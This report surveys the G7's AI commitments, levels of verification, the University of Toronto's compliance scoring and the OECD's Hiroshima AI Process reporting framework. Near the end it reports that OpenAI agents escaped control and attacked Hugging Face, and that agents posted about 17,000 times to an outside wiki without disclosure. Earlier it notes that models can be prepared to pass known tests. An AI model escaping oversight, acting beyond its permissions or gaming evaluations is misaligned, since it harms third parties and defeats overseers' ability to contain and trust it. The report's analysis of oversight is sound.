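# The G7 and the prospects for a wider international framework to verify AI commitments

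## What the G7 is and what verifying an AI commitment means

The Group of Seven, or G7, is an informal group of wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. Since 2023 the group has issued texts containing promises about advanced artificial intelligence, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments commit themselves in some of these texts and ask AI companies to follow certain practices voluntarily in others. Verification means finding out whether governments and companies keep such promises. Arms control experts have decades of practice at it, but the methods for AI are new and many remain untried.

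### A club without a treaty

Six countries founded the group in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the other members suspended it for annexing Crimea. The EU has participated fully since 1981 as a "nonenumerated" member, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission both attend, so a summit of seven countries seats nine leaders. The EU never chairs the group because it is a bloc of 27 nations rather than a single country, according to Malay Mail (2026).

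The G7 presidency passes to a different country each year. Canada held it in 2025, France holds it in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027. The presiding country does much of what a permanent staff would do in other organisations. It sets the agenda, hosts the summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings, pays for the work and decides which outside countries to invite. France set up seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups for its year.

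The G7 operates by custom. It has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2026). It has no founding treaty, so there is no court to hear complaints under one, and no staff stay on from one presidency to the next to check whether earlier promises were kept. The group also has no formal powers, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s report *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), and mostly coordinates policy and exchanges views.

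The G7's members are powerful. They produced about 45 percent of the world's output in 2025, according to CFR, and they have imposed coordinated sanctions on Russia. But each member imposed those sanctions under its own laws. A G7 promise on AI could likewise compel someone only if a government enforced it at home.

### Five questions about any promise

The UN report *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), by a panel of government experts on arms control, describes verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party complies with its obligations. A slightly stricter definition helps for AI. Here, verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps a stated rule, where that party does not wholly control the evidence. A company that sends a regulator its own test results has supplied evidence, but this alone is not verification because the company chose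 which results to send.

Verification is different from evaluation, though people often swap the two words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true. For example, an evaluator might find that a model can write working attack code, while a verifier would check the company's claim that it tested for this before launch.

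Anyone who proposes to verify an AI commitment owes an answer to five questions.

1. What is the rule? The UN panel recommended that states define their commitments so that effective verification is possible, and listed precise wording among the things that decide whether anyone can detect a breach. "Develop AI responsibly" fails at once, since no evidence could ever settle the matter. A ceiling on compute, the computing work that goes into training a model, does much better. Precision has its own trap, though: a model can stay under the ceiling and still be dangerous.
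2. Who has to keep it? It may be a company, or a government, or a government that must in turn restrain its companies. The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process of 2023 is a text that governments wrote and developers are supposed to follow.
3. What counts as evidence? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the job in two. An inspector has to check that declared activities are what the party says they are, and also that there are no undeclared ones. The second half is much the harder, because it means showing that something does not exist.
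4. Who inspects? Candidates include an auditor, a national regulator, a rival state and an international body. Letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, as Brundage and colleagues point out.
5. What follows a breach? The UN panel held that verification deters cheating only if the consequences are clear and assured. The inspector need not be the one who punishes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, refers apparent breaches to governments, chiefly through the UN Security Council.

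A regime can handle four of these questions well and still fail on the fifth. It can also have excellent inspectors but a rule too vague for them to apply.

### Four levels of checking

If a developer states publicly that it tests models for dangerous cyber abilities before release, how much an outsider can conclude from the statement depends on the level of checking behind it.

At the lowest level, there is only the published promise. It shows that the developer has publicly accepted the idea, and customers, journalists and its own staff can quote it later, but it does not show that anyone ran a test. The promise is also very easy to keep. A developer could ask the model ten simple questions on the morning of the launch and truthfully say that it had tested. And because the promise applies only to release, it does not cover a powerful model that a developer may use internally and never sell.

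The second level is self-reporting, in which the developer publishes an account of its own practices and no outsider checks it. The OECD-hosted Reporting Framework, in which developers describe how they follow the Hiroshima code, is an example. For the cyber promise, the account might list the tests, their dates, the scores and the person with authority to stop a launch. Such an account is useful because insiders know things that no outsider can see, and because specific statements are easier to disprove later than vague ones. But the reader still has to trust that the developer ran the tests as described and reported the bad results along with the good. Brundage and colleagues are sceptical because the company judging whether a model is safe enough to launch is also racing to launch it.

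At the third level, independent evaluation, someone outside the company tests the model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that developers generally allow such evaluators only "black box" access. The evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but cannot inspect the training data, the algorithms or the weights, which are the learned numbers that make the model work. According to Brundage and colleagues, an auditor with a few weeks of this access and a limited amount of confidential information could catch a model that produces working attack code under standard test methods, or a safeguard that plainly fails. The auditor would probably miss an ability that takes real skill to draw out, and any model the company had not mentioned. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

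An evaluator's finding about a model doesn't show whether the company kept its promise to test it. If an evaluator tests a model in March and finds it harmless, that is no evidence that the company tested it in February. To check the promise, an outsider needs access to the company's records and staff. Brundage and colleagues' next grade of audit provides some of this. Over several months, the auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff, confirm that the company followed its release procedure, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. This would expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a determined liar, because the auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

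Keeping the tests secret also matters because, as Harack warns, a developer that knows the questions in advance can prepare a model to pass them without reducing the underlying danger.

The fourth level is inspection or technical monitoring that can expose a false declaration. Suppose the developer declares three models and hands over honest cyber test results for each, but has also trained and deployed a fourth. An auditor cannot find the fourth model by reading those results, because it is not in them. Finding it takes a source that the developer does not control, such as a whistleblower, a surprise visit to an undeclared site, or monitoring of chips that accounts for all the computing done on them.

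Arms control offers precedents of varying strength for surprise inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for short-notice inspections anywhere, and states have no right to refuse them. The IAEA's special inspections can in principle reach undeclared sites, but in practice they need the consent of the state concerned. The UN panel said that both kinds work only if inspectors know where to look, arrive before the evidence disappears and have free access.

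With this level in place, an outsider could say with some confidence that the developer had tested every large model before releasing it, but not whether the tests were any good. Baker and colleagues treat test quality as a separate unsolved problem. They also exclude small-scale computing from most of their proposals, so small-scale use of a dangerous model could go undetected.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the two grades of audit designed to catch deliberate deception were not yet feasible. They guessed that the less strict one might be ready in early 2027 and the stricter one in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less concerned about the technology, because physical inspections of data centres can often replace tools that do not exist yet. If they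 are right, much of the obstacle is political, because inspectors would need permission to enter.

No known G7 text creates this fourth level. At the Évian summit of June 2026, the leaders agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, as quoted in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). That points to the third level. In their statement on growth (G7, 2026), a political text with no legal force, the leaders also told their finance ministers and central bank governors to assess what frontier AI models could do to financial stability, productivity and labour markets, as reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). This assignment does not give anyone the right to enter a data centre.

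### Checking a company and checking a state

The developer in the example is subject to a country's laws. A regulator can demand its files and a court can fine it. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements and work on its premises, and an unhappy employee can go to an outside authority. Verification means checking the company's safety practices, including what it tests, who signs off and how it guards its models.

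Most of those tools stop working when the party being verified is a government rather than a company. A government runs the courts, can silence a whistleblower, and may have military reasons to keep inspectors out of a building. It may also have an intelligence service that is good at hiding things. The other parties to an agreement have to assume that the government is able and motivated to cheat, so they check its compliance with satellite images, their own spies, or monitoring hardware that both sides have taken apart and approved. Brundage and colleagues call the evidence from their strictest audit "treaty-grade", and suggest that cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards may eventually require it.

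A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Every company in a country could test its models faithfully while the government trained a forbidden model in a military data centre. A company could also break the law even if the government had passed it as promised and enforced it in good faith.

In practice the two checks overlap, since a state will often keep its side of an agreement by regulating companies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect verification. In direct verification, a foreign state or an international body examines the activity itself. In indirect verification, it relies on an intermediary, usually a national regulator, and checks whether the country has put the agreed standards into its own law. Civil aviation and shipping have similar arrangements. The states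 doing the checking will tend to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information, but those being checked will tend to prefer the indirect kind, which keeps outsiders away from their secrets.

A third option is for states to send teams of experts to inspect one another. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, does this through "mutual evaluations". The French Foreign Ministry lists creating the task force among the G7's achievements. So the G7 has been able to start a body that checks on governments, despite having no treaty or secretariat of its own.

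Whether the same approach would work for AI depends heavily on the rule. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal and, within political limits, agreements to share knowledge of AI risks. They do not think states could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but they expect five years of serious effort would make it possible. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after that effort.

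## How a G7 promise is made and followed up

When the G7's leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, they promised a shared guide to help small firms adopt AI. Six months later, their ministers published the guide as a set of practical steps. The promise had little bearing on AI safety, but it went through most of the stages a G7 commitment can go through, and officials publicly documented several of them.

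### From the host's priorities to the ministers' text

The country holding the presidency chooses the themes. Italy, the host in 2024, produced a report on what helps and hinders AI adoption in small companies, and Canada continued the subject in 2025. France's economy minister, digital minister and central bank governor presented the finance and digital policy priorities for its 2026 presidency in February, according to the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto.

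The sherpas, who are the leaders' personal representatives, then prepare the summit and negotiate the text that the leaders will issue. In France the job traditionally goes to the president's diplomatic adviser, according to the French Foreign Ministry. Sherpas have met four or five times a year since 1975, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Official-Level Meetings and Documents*.

Ministers often work out the details of what the leaders agreed. At Kananaskis, the leaders explicitly asked their ministers to explore investments that would speed up the use of AI in government and to deliver a workplan on AI and energy before the end of the year (Kirton 2025, *G7 AI Governance*). Energy and environment ministers produced the workplan in Toronto at the end of October, and Kirton counts 21 new commitments in it. The industry, digital and technology ministers, who met in Montréal in December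 2025, produced the guide for small firms. They wrote in their G7 statement that they were responding to the leaders' commitments from June.

Much of the drafting happens in working groups or at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does economic research and sets standards. In 2023, OECD staff wrote a report on generative AI using material from a G7 working group, and G7 digital ministers welcomed it that September. In October the leaders welcomed a set of principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, and the ministers later added further pieces. The OECD also wrote a discussion paper on small firms and AI for the later Montréal meeting.

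Follow-up is limited. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* lists what members are doing for small firms, including a Canadian programme worth $174 million over three years. Members supplied the information themselves and could include "existing and planned" programmes, so a government could fill its entry without having done anything new since the summit. The G7 has had an Accountability Working Group since 2010, but it reports on development pledges.

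### What consensus does to the wording

G7 members usually decide by consensus, according to the online guide *About G7*. A single government can therefore hold up a sentence until the others drop the subject or find wording it will accept.

Canada decided before the Kananaskis summit not to issue a traditional joint communiqué, a single long text covering the whole agenda. It opted for separate joint statements on particular subjects, as The Hill Times' *G7 summit wraps without reaching full consensus on Ukraine* reported. The Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit* treats the missing communiqué as evidence of divisions, particularly between the United States and the other members. Both accounts can be true, since a host that expects disagreement has good reason to avoid negotiating a single text.

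The wording of the AI texts lets members avoid firm obligations in several ways. In their *Statement on AI for Prosperity*, the G7 leaders wrote that "interested" members planned to strengthen a fund for AI in developing countries, which obliged no particular member to contribute. In the body of the statement they "commit to" publish the guide for small firms, but in the annex they only "intend to" deliver it. Governments "can choose" whether to follow the guide's recommendations. A year earlier, at Apulia in Italy, the leaders had promised to make their rules on AI more compatible while recognising that approaches might vary between members. Because the negotiations are private, outsiders can't tell which government asked for which phrase.

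Consensus can also change what a text is about. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom refused to join the statement issued at an AI summit in Paris. Four months later both agreed to the Kananaskis statement, which is mostly about AI adoption and growth. Kirton found that only eight of its 47 commitments recognised any risk, compared with 21 of the 24 AI commitments G7 leaders made in 2018, and considers the shift deliberate.

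A G7 text's authority depends on who agreed to it. All the leaders agree to a leaders' statement, so a minister who ignores it is ignoring their own head of government. The ministers responsible for a subject agree to a ministerial declaration. The UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) summarises the one from Montréal, which covers AI, quantum technology, the digital economy and supply chains. A chair's statement is the host's own summary, and the other members don't have to stand by its wording.

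None of these texts is legally binding. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* argues that G7 decisions still have considerable political impact because many other countries and international organisations look to them. The differences in weight between the texts are conventions that people apply loosely. Kirton, for example, describes the Kananaskis chair's summary as "agreed" and counts 18 commitments in it.

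### AI at the summits from 2018 to 2025

G7 leaders made their first commitments on AI in 2018, when they adopted the *Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* at Charlevoix in Canada. They promised, among other things, to promote research into safety, protect privacy, retrain workers and encourage voluntary codes of conduct on digital security. The text did not assign anyone to monitor or report on these promises.

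Canada and France used their G7 presidencies in 2018 and 2019 to start the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which brings governments and experts together on AI policy. It later began working jointly with the OECD. G7 leaders have since mentioned GPAI in several texts as a partner in discussions or a source of support. They did not ask it to check on a member or a company in any of the AI commitments that Kirton lists.

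After Charlevoix, the leaders paid less attention to AI for a while. At Biarritz in 2019 they made one commitment on it, to "continue to explore ways" to advance their work and share research. They made none in 2020. In 2021 they made one, to rally partners around the G7's approach to AI ahead of a GPAI summit in Paris, and in 2022 they again made none.

Generative AI brought the subject back to the G7's agenda. At Hiroshima in May 2023, the leaders told their ministers to set up talks on it within the year, which became the Hiroshima AI Process. Because the task had a deadline, anyone could check whether the ministers had met it. The 2024 Apulia summit produced 25 commitments on AI. The leaders promised an action plan for AI at work, closer coordination between their national AI institutes, and a "brand", or label, for organisations that voluntarily take part in reporting under the Hiroshima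 code. Customers can learn from such a label that a company has filled in a questionnaire, but not whether its answers are true.

At Kananaskis in 2025, the leaders created a network to spread AI in government, launched a competition for public-sector AI projects and adopted a roadmap for small firms. Their energy workplan had a deadline. The closest they came to checking safety practices at AI companies was a promise to "raise awareness" of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code.

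The G7 Research Group counted 148 commitments at Kananaskis, of which 70, or 47 percent, concerned digital matters. Of those 70, 22 were about quantum technology, leaving 48 on AI, or about a third of the summit's total. The count also depends heavily on how the group splits up sentences. The guide for small firms appears four times in Kirton's list: once as a promise to publish it, once as an intention to deliver it, and twice as descriptions of what it will contain. The group counted one sentence about what quantum technology "will require" as five commitments. The 47 percent is therefore decent evidence of what the leaders chose to talk about, but much weaker evidence of how many separate things they committed to do.

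### How the University of Toronto scores compliance

The G7 Research Group has published compliance reports every year since 1996. Its analysts follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Under the manual, a commitment must be a distinct and measurable promise about the future that politically binds the members themselves. Statements that use "commit", "pledge" or "will" count, while those that use "welcome" or "urge" generally do not.

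The group cannot assess every commitment, so it selects some each year, including 20 of the 148 made at Kananaskis. Its main criteria are importance, balance between subjects and fit with the summit's themes. As secondary criteria, it may prefer commitments that members can fulfil within a year and for which reliable information exists. This preference is sensible for a volunteer project, but it probably makes the group less likely to select commitments about what happens inside AI companies, where public information is scarce.

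Analysts then look for government actions between one summit and the next. Each member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or for acting against the promise. A member also gets −1 if analysts search everywhere and find no relevant action. To turn an average into a percentage, the group adds one, divides by two and multiplies by 100. A promise that every member only partly kept would therefore score 50 percent.

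One promise made at the 2025 Kananaskis summit was to sustain investment in AI programmes for small firms. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives six of the eight members, counting the EU, a score of +1, and gives Japan and the United States 0. The average is 0.75, which the report converts to 88 percent. Its analysts are unpaid and rely on public documents and media coverage.

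The group has scored at least seven commitments on AI. The figures up to 2023 come from Kirton, and the 2024 figure comes from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025).

| Summit | What the leaders promised | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | Promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% | Kirton |
| Biarritz 2019 | Continue to explore ways to advance AI work and share research | 100% | Kirton |
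| Cornwall 2021 | Rally partners around the G7's approach to AI | 94% | Kirton |
| Hiroshima 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% | Kirton |
| Apulia 2024 | Ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% | Rudolph and MacKellar |
| Kananaskis 2025 | Sustain investment in AI programmes for small firms | 88% | van Nieuwstadt and Goheen |
| Kananaskis 2025 | Adopt AI to help build better energy systems and supply chains | 88% | van Nieuwstadt and Goheen |

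Kirton finds that the first four scores average 92 percent, compares this with the G7's all-time average of 78 percent across all subjects, and concludes that governments carry out at home what their leaders jointly promise. Four commitments are weak evidence for that conclusion. The 2023 score also comes from outside that year's main report, the *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024). That report assessed 20 of 653 commitments, and none of the 20 mentioned AI. The closest was a promise to increase trust in the digital world, which scored 94 percent.

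The G7's record on digital commitments more broadly is weaker. Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counts 332 commitments on digital subjects, AI and quantum technology since the G7 began, 271 of them since 2016. Of these, 22 have been assessed, with average compliance of 74 percent, slightly below the average for all subjects. The United Kingdom scored highest, at 90 percent, and Italy lowest, at 51 percent. The yearly scores are hard to reconcile with the 74 percent average, because Scott gives 72 percent as the lowest for any year and reports others of 94, 97 and 100 percent.

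In the latest results, the six digital commitments from Kananaskis scored between 88 and 100 percent, while all 20 assessed commitments averaged 80 percent. The overall averages for the two previous summits were 92 and 96 percent.

### What a high score means

None of the seven AI promises in the table was about whether a model is safe. The one from Charlevoix was about retraining workers. The one from Hiroshima led to a code of conduct for developers, but ministers could keep that promise in full just by starting the talks. At Biarritz the leaders promised to continue exploring, which it is hard to imagine a government failing to do, and the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave all eight members full marks.

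The manual acknowledges part of this problem by distinguishing what governments do, which the group scores, from whether those actions achieve what the leaders wanted, which is a separate question. A government that funded ten training schemes for AI workers would still score +1 on its training promise even if a company in its capital released a dangerous model.

The assessment of the Apulia promise on AI at work shows how generous the scoring can be. Rudolph and MacKellar gave full marks (+1) to any member with at least four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change work or leading an international summit on AI and work. The evidence for the United States included an award of up to $458 million to a South Korean chipmaker for a factory in Indiana, and the Trump administration's repeal in January 2025 of the previous government's executive order on safe and trustworthy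 AI. Rudolph and MacKellar acknowledge that this repeal removed regulations on AI governance. The United States still got +1 because the analyst judged that its programmes on education, apprenticeships and inclusion outweighed the deregulation.

That judgement is defensible, since the promise concerned equal opportunities at work and the order was mainly about safety. But it means that an "AI commitment" can receive a score of 94 percent even if a leading AI power dismantles its main safety order that year.

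The compliance score does not show that the G7 caused a government to act either. Under the manual, a government can count as compliant if it fulfils a promise by chance, or if it had done everything before the summit and didn't reverse it. *From commitments to coordination*, an article in *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, cites the EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI as progress after Kananaskis, but the EU had announced that plan in February 2025, four months before the leaders met.

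Kirton has tried to correct for easy promises. A March 2026 addition to the manual counts promises to do more than before as ambitious, but not promises to "continue", "sustain" or "support". By this test, 93 percent of commitments at the first summit in 1975 were ambitious, compared with 60 percent of the 20 that the group assessed from Kananaskis. Halving the scores of the unambitious ones cut the interim average for Kananaskis from 75 to 61 percent. The manual wrongly presents it as a finding that members complied with only 35 percent of the unambitious promises, because that figure is the score after halving. The overall average implies that the score before halving was about 70 percent, close to the 78 percent for ambitious promises, so there is little sign that members keep ambitious promises much better than unambitious ones.

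The scores are still useful because the group publishes its criteria and evidence, applies the same test to every member, and invites corrections. It also gives low scores when members promise a specific product and don't deliver it. For example, the leaders at Kananaskis promised a roadmap for critical minerals markets, and that promise scored 31 percent. If the G7 promised something equally concrete about AI safety, such as a law requiring outside tests before release, the method could show which governments had passed one, but not whether companies obeyed it.

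Assessing whether developers keep their word requires someone to score the companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. These scores come much closer to showing whether developers keep their word, but they still rely on what the companies chose to disclose. A company that tested carefully but published little would lose marks, and one that published a false account could gain them.

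## Company self-reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 learns what AI companies do about safety mostly by asking them. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary questionnaire, the Reporting Framework, and published the answers in full. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each answered it twice.

### The principles and the code

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) produced two main texts in 2023: guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and a code of conduct with more detailed guidance for developers. That December, the G7's digital ministers adopted a larger package containing both, and the leaders then endorsed it, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an independent study of the scheme.

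The code consists of 11 actions. In short, developers should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment;
3. publish what their systems can do, what they can't, and what they are suitable for;
4. work towards sharing information and reporting incidents;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing AI risk;
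6. invest in cybersecurity, physical security and protection against insiders;
7. develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
8. prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks;
9. prioritise AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate;
11. take care over the data they feed in, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

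These actions are voluntary, and the code sets no minimum for any of them. The fourth is especially weak, because a company can spend years working towards reporting incidents without reporting any.

### How the questionnaire works

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring how companies apply the code. A G7 working group then called on the OECD to find a way to do this, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft of the reporting framework that summer, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The OECD launched the final version at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

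An organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may submit a report if its home jurisdiction belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Small and little-known organisations can take part, and a South Korean preparatory school has reported in both years.

The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, in seven areas:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
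- how it manages them and keeps information secure;
- what it publishes about its systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it labels AI-generated content;
- what safety research it does or pays for;
- what it does to spread the benefits of AI.

The OECD checks little before publishing a company's answers. Under the rules of the first version, OECD staff confirmed that the organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had provided working links. They could also ask for supporting information that would stay private, but they could not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD now states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before they go online, and that the HAIP brand does not certify compliance with the code.

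The organisation itself must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and it must leave out anything confidential. The confidentiality rule is sensible for a public website, but it prevents even a company that wants to prove its claims from doing so there, because the company would have to omit evidence such as full test logs and records of security failures.

Organisations can submit at any time. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they must complete the questionnaire again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may ask for additional submissions in between.

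### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The OECD (2026) says the aim was to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized companies. Many questions now start with boxes to tick, followed by space to explain. The form also distinguishes between companies that build models, those that build applications on top of them and those that only use the result, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it.

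Some of the new questions are a clear improvement. One yes-or-no question in the first version was whether the organisation used incident reports to help identify risks. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a company also has to describe how it uses such reports to update its risk assessments and trigger corrective action. A question on secure testing now lists specific measures, including isolating the test network and restricting a system's access to the internet. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some autonomy. A company that has agents can tick controls such as limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs of its actions.

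The incident questions are still about procedure. A company has to state whether it keeps records of how it dealt with reported incidents, and it may add when it would alert senior managers or outsiders. It does not have to state how many incidents it had or what happened in any of them, so a company with one minor incident could truthfully submit the same answer as a company with fifty serious ones.

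Some of the companies that answer the questions also helped to write them. Microsoft has said that it contributed to the OECD-led task force behind version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. Company involvement probably makes the questions easier to answer, but it also gives companies a say in which questions are left out.

### Who has reported and who hasn't

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, which ended in April 2025, and six more by the end of that year. The OECD published the next large batch, 31 reports, on 2 October 2026, and four more followed in November.

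The OECD's list as of 30 November 2026 makes the rise from 19 to 31 less impressive. Sixteen of the 31 organisations had already reported in 2025. Nine of the 15 newcomers were French, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a marketplace for freelancers. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and no French organisation had reported in 2025. No organisation from the United Kingdom or Italy has reported in either year, although Italy held the presidency when the G7 commissioned the scheme. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not renewed, and their reports were all more than 12 months old.

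What matters most for frontier AI is which developers are on the list. The page counts for 2025 come from Bogen and colleagues.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, up to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported (30 pages) | Reported |
| Anthropic | Reported (10 pages) | Reported |
| Microsoft | Reported (60 pages) | Reported |
| Google | Reported (28 pages) | Very probably reported |
| Amazon | Reported (23 pages) | Absent |
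| Cohere | Absent | Reported |
| Mistral | Absent | Absent |
| Meta | Absent | Absent |
| xAI | Absent | Absent |
| DeepSeek | Absent | Absent |

DeepSeek may not be eligible, since China does not belong to the OECD. The other absent companies do not face this obstacle. Two of them, Amazon and Mistral, were among the more than 50 organisations that had pledged by late May 2026 to report under the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Six months later, only about 20 of those organisations had reported. Others may still do so, because the OECD will use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

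The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of them has ever submitted a HAIP report. This overlap may be partly circular, because graders have little to credit when a company discloses little. Even so, judging the industry by the OECD's reports would make it look better than it is.

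### Two answers to the same question

In April 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both answered a question about how they test whether a model is ready to leave development, for example by red-teaming. In red-teaming, people attack a system or try to provoke it into harmful behaviour.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) includes some checkable details about outside testing. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and had access to several versions of the model over several months. OpenAI also names the American and British government AI institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo, among those that helped assess its models. It reports their findings "where possible and relevant".

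Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence directing the reader to a section of the company's website. Most of its other answers do the same. Anthropic may have seen no point in repeating what it had already published, so the short answers are not evidence that it tested less.

To confirm OpenAI's answer, an outsider would need:

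- a list of the testers with their contracts and dates, to check the numbers;
- a record of which versions of GPT-4o they received, and how close the last of them was to the one customers got;
- all of their findings, including those OpenAI did not publish;
- the documents behind the launch decision, to see what OpenAI fixed and what it decided to live with;
- accounts from METR, Apollo and the government institutes of how much access and time they had.

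To check Anthropic's answer, an auditor would first need a copy of the linked page, *Voluntary Commitments*, as it was on 15 April 2025, to establish what the company had claimed. Anthropic can edit the page at any time and has done so. By July 2026 the page referred to a framework for complying with SB 53, a Californian law that did not exist when Anthropic submitted its report. The auditor would then have to ask for test plans, results, launch records and the outside assessors' own accounts.

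OpenAI's answer is more useful to an auditor because it contains statements that could turn out to be false. But even if every figure is right, a reader still doesn't know whether the hundred testers found anything serious.

The report has a similar gap on secure testing. OpenAI wrote that it ran certain tests in environments with logging, monitoring and access restricted to authorised users. These measures mostly concern which people can get in. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI and two independent research firms later published technical reports on the incident. The attack came 15 months after OpenAI's answer, so it does not show that the answer was false, but it does show how little a reader could have learned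 from the answer about whether a model could get out.

Incident handling is harder still to judge from a company's own account. Both companies answered "yes" in 2025 when asked whether they used incident reports to identify risks. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers and reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history, which OpenAI did not control. OpenAI's "yes" may well have been true, since a company can use incident reports internally without disclosing the incidents publicly.

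The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a better idea of what a useful incident report contains. Its signatories must give the authorities a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role in it, the root cause and the corrective action, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on severity. An auditor could check such a report against server logs and victims' accounts, but would have far less to check in a yearly description of a company's incident procedures.

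*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews the literature and identifies seven choices that designers of these systems have to make, including who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, how enforcement works and what happens after a report arrives. The HAIP questionnaire collects information about some of these choices but leaves each company to make them for itself.

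OpenAI has promised its own framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events.

### What studies of the reports found

The OECD published the first large study in September 2025, comparing answers from 20 organisations across the seven areas of the questionnaire. In announcing the results, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk. The study is a good inventory of what companies report doing, but poor evidence of improvement, since there was no earlier round to compare with and nobody had tested the claims. Hersey (2025),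 in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure, and that companies often cited EU law as an influence on how they govern AI.

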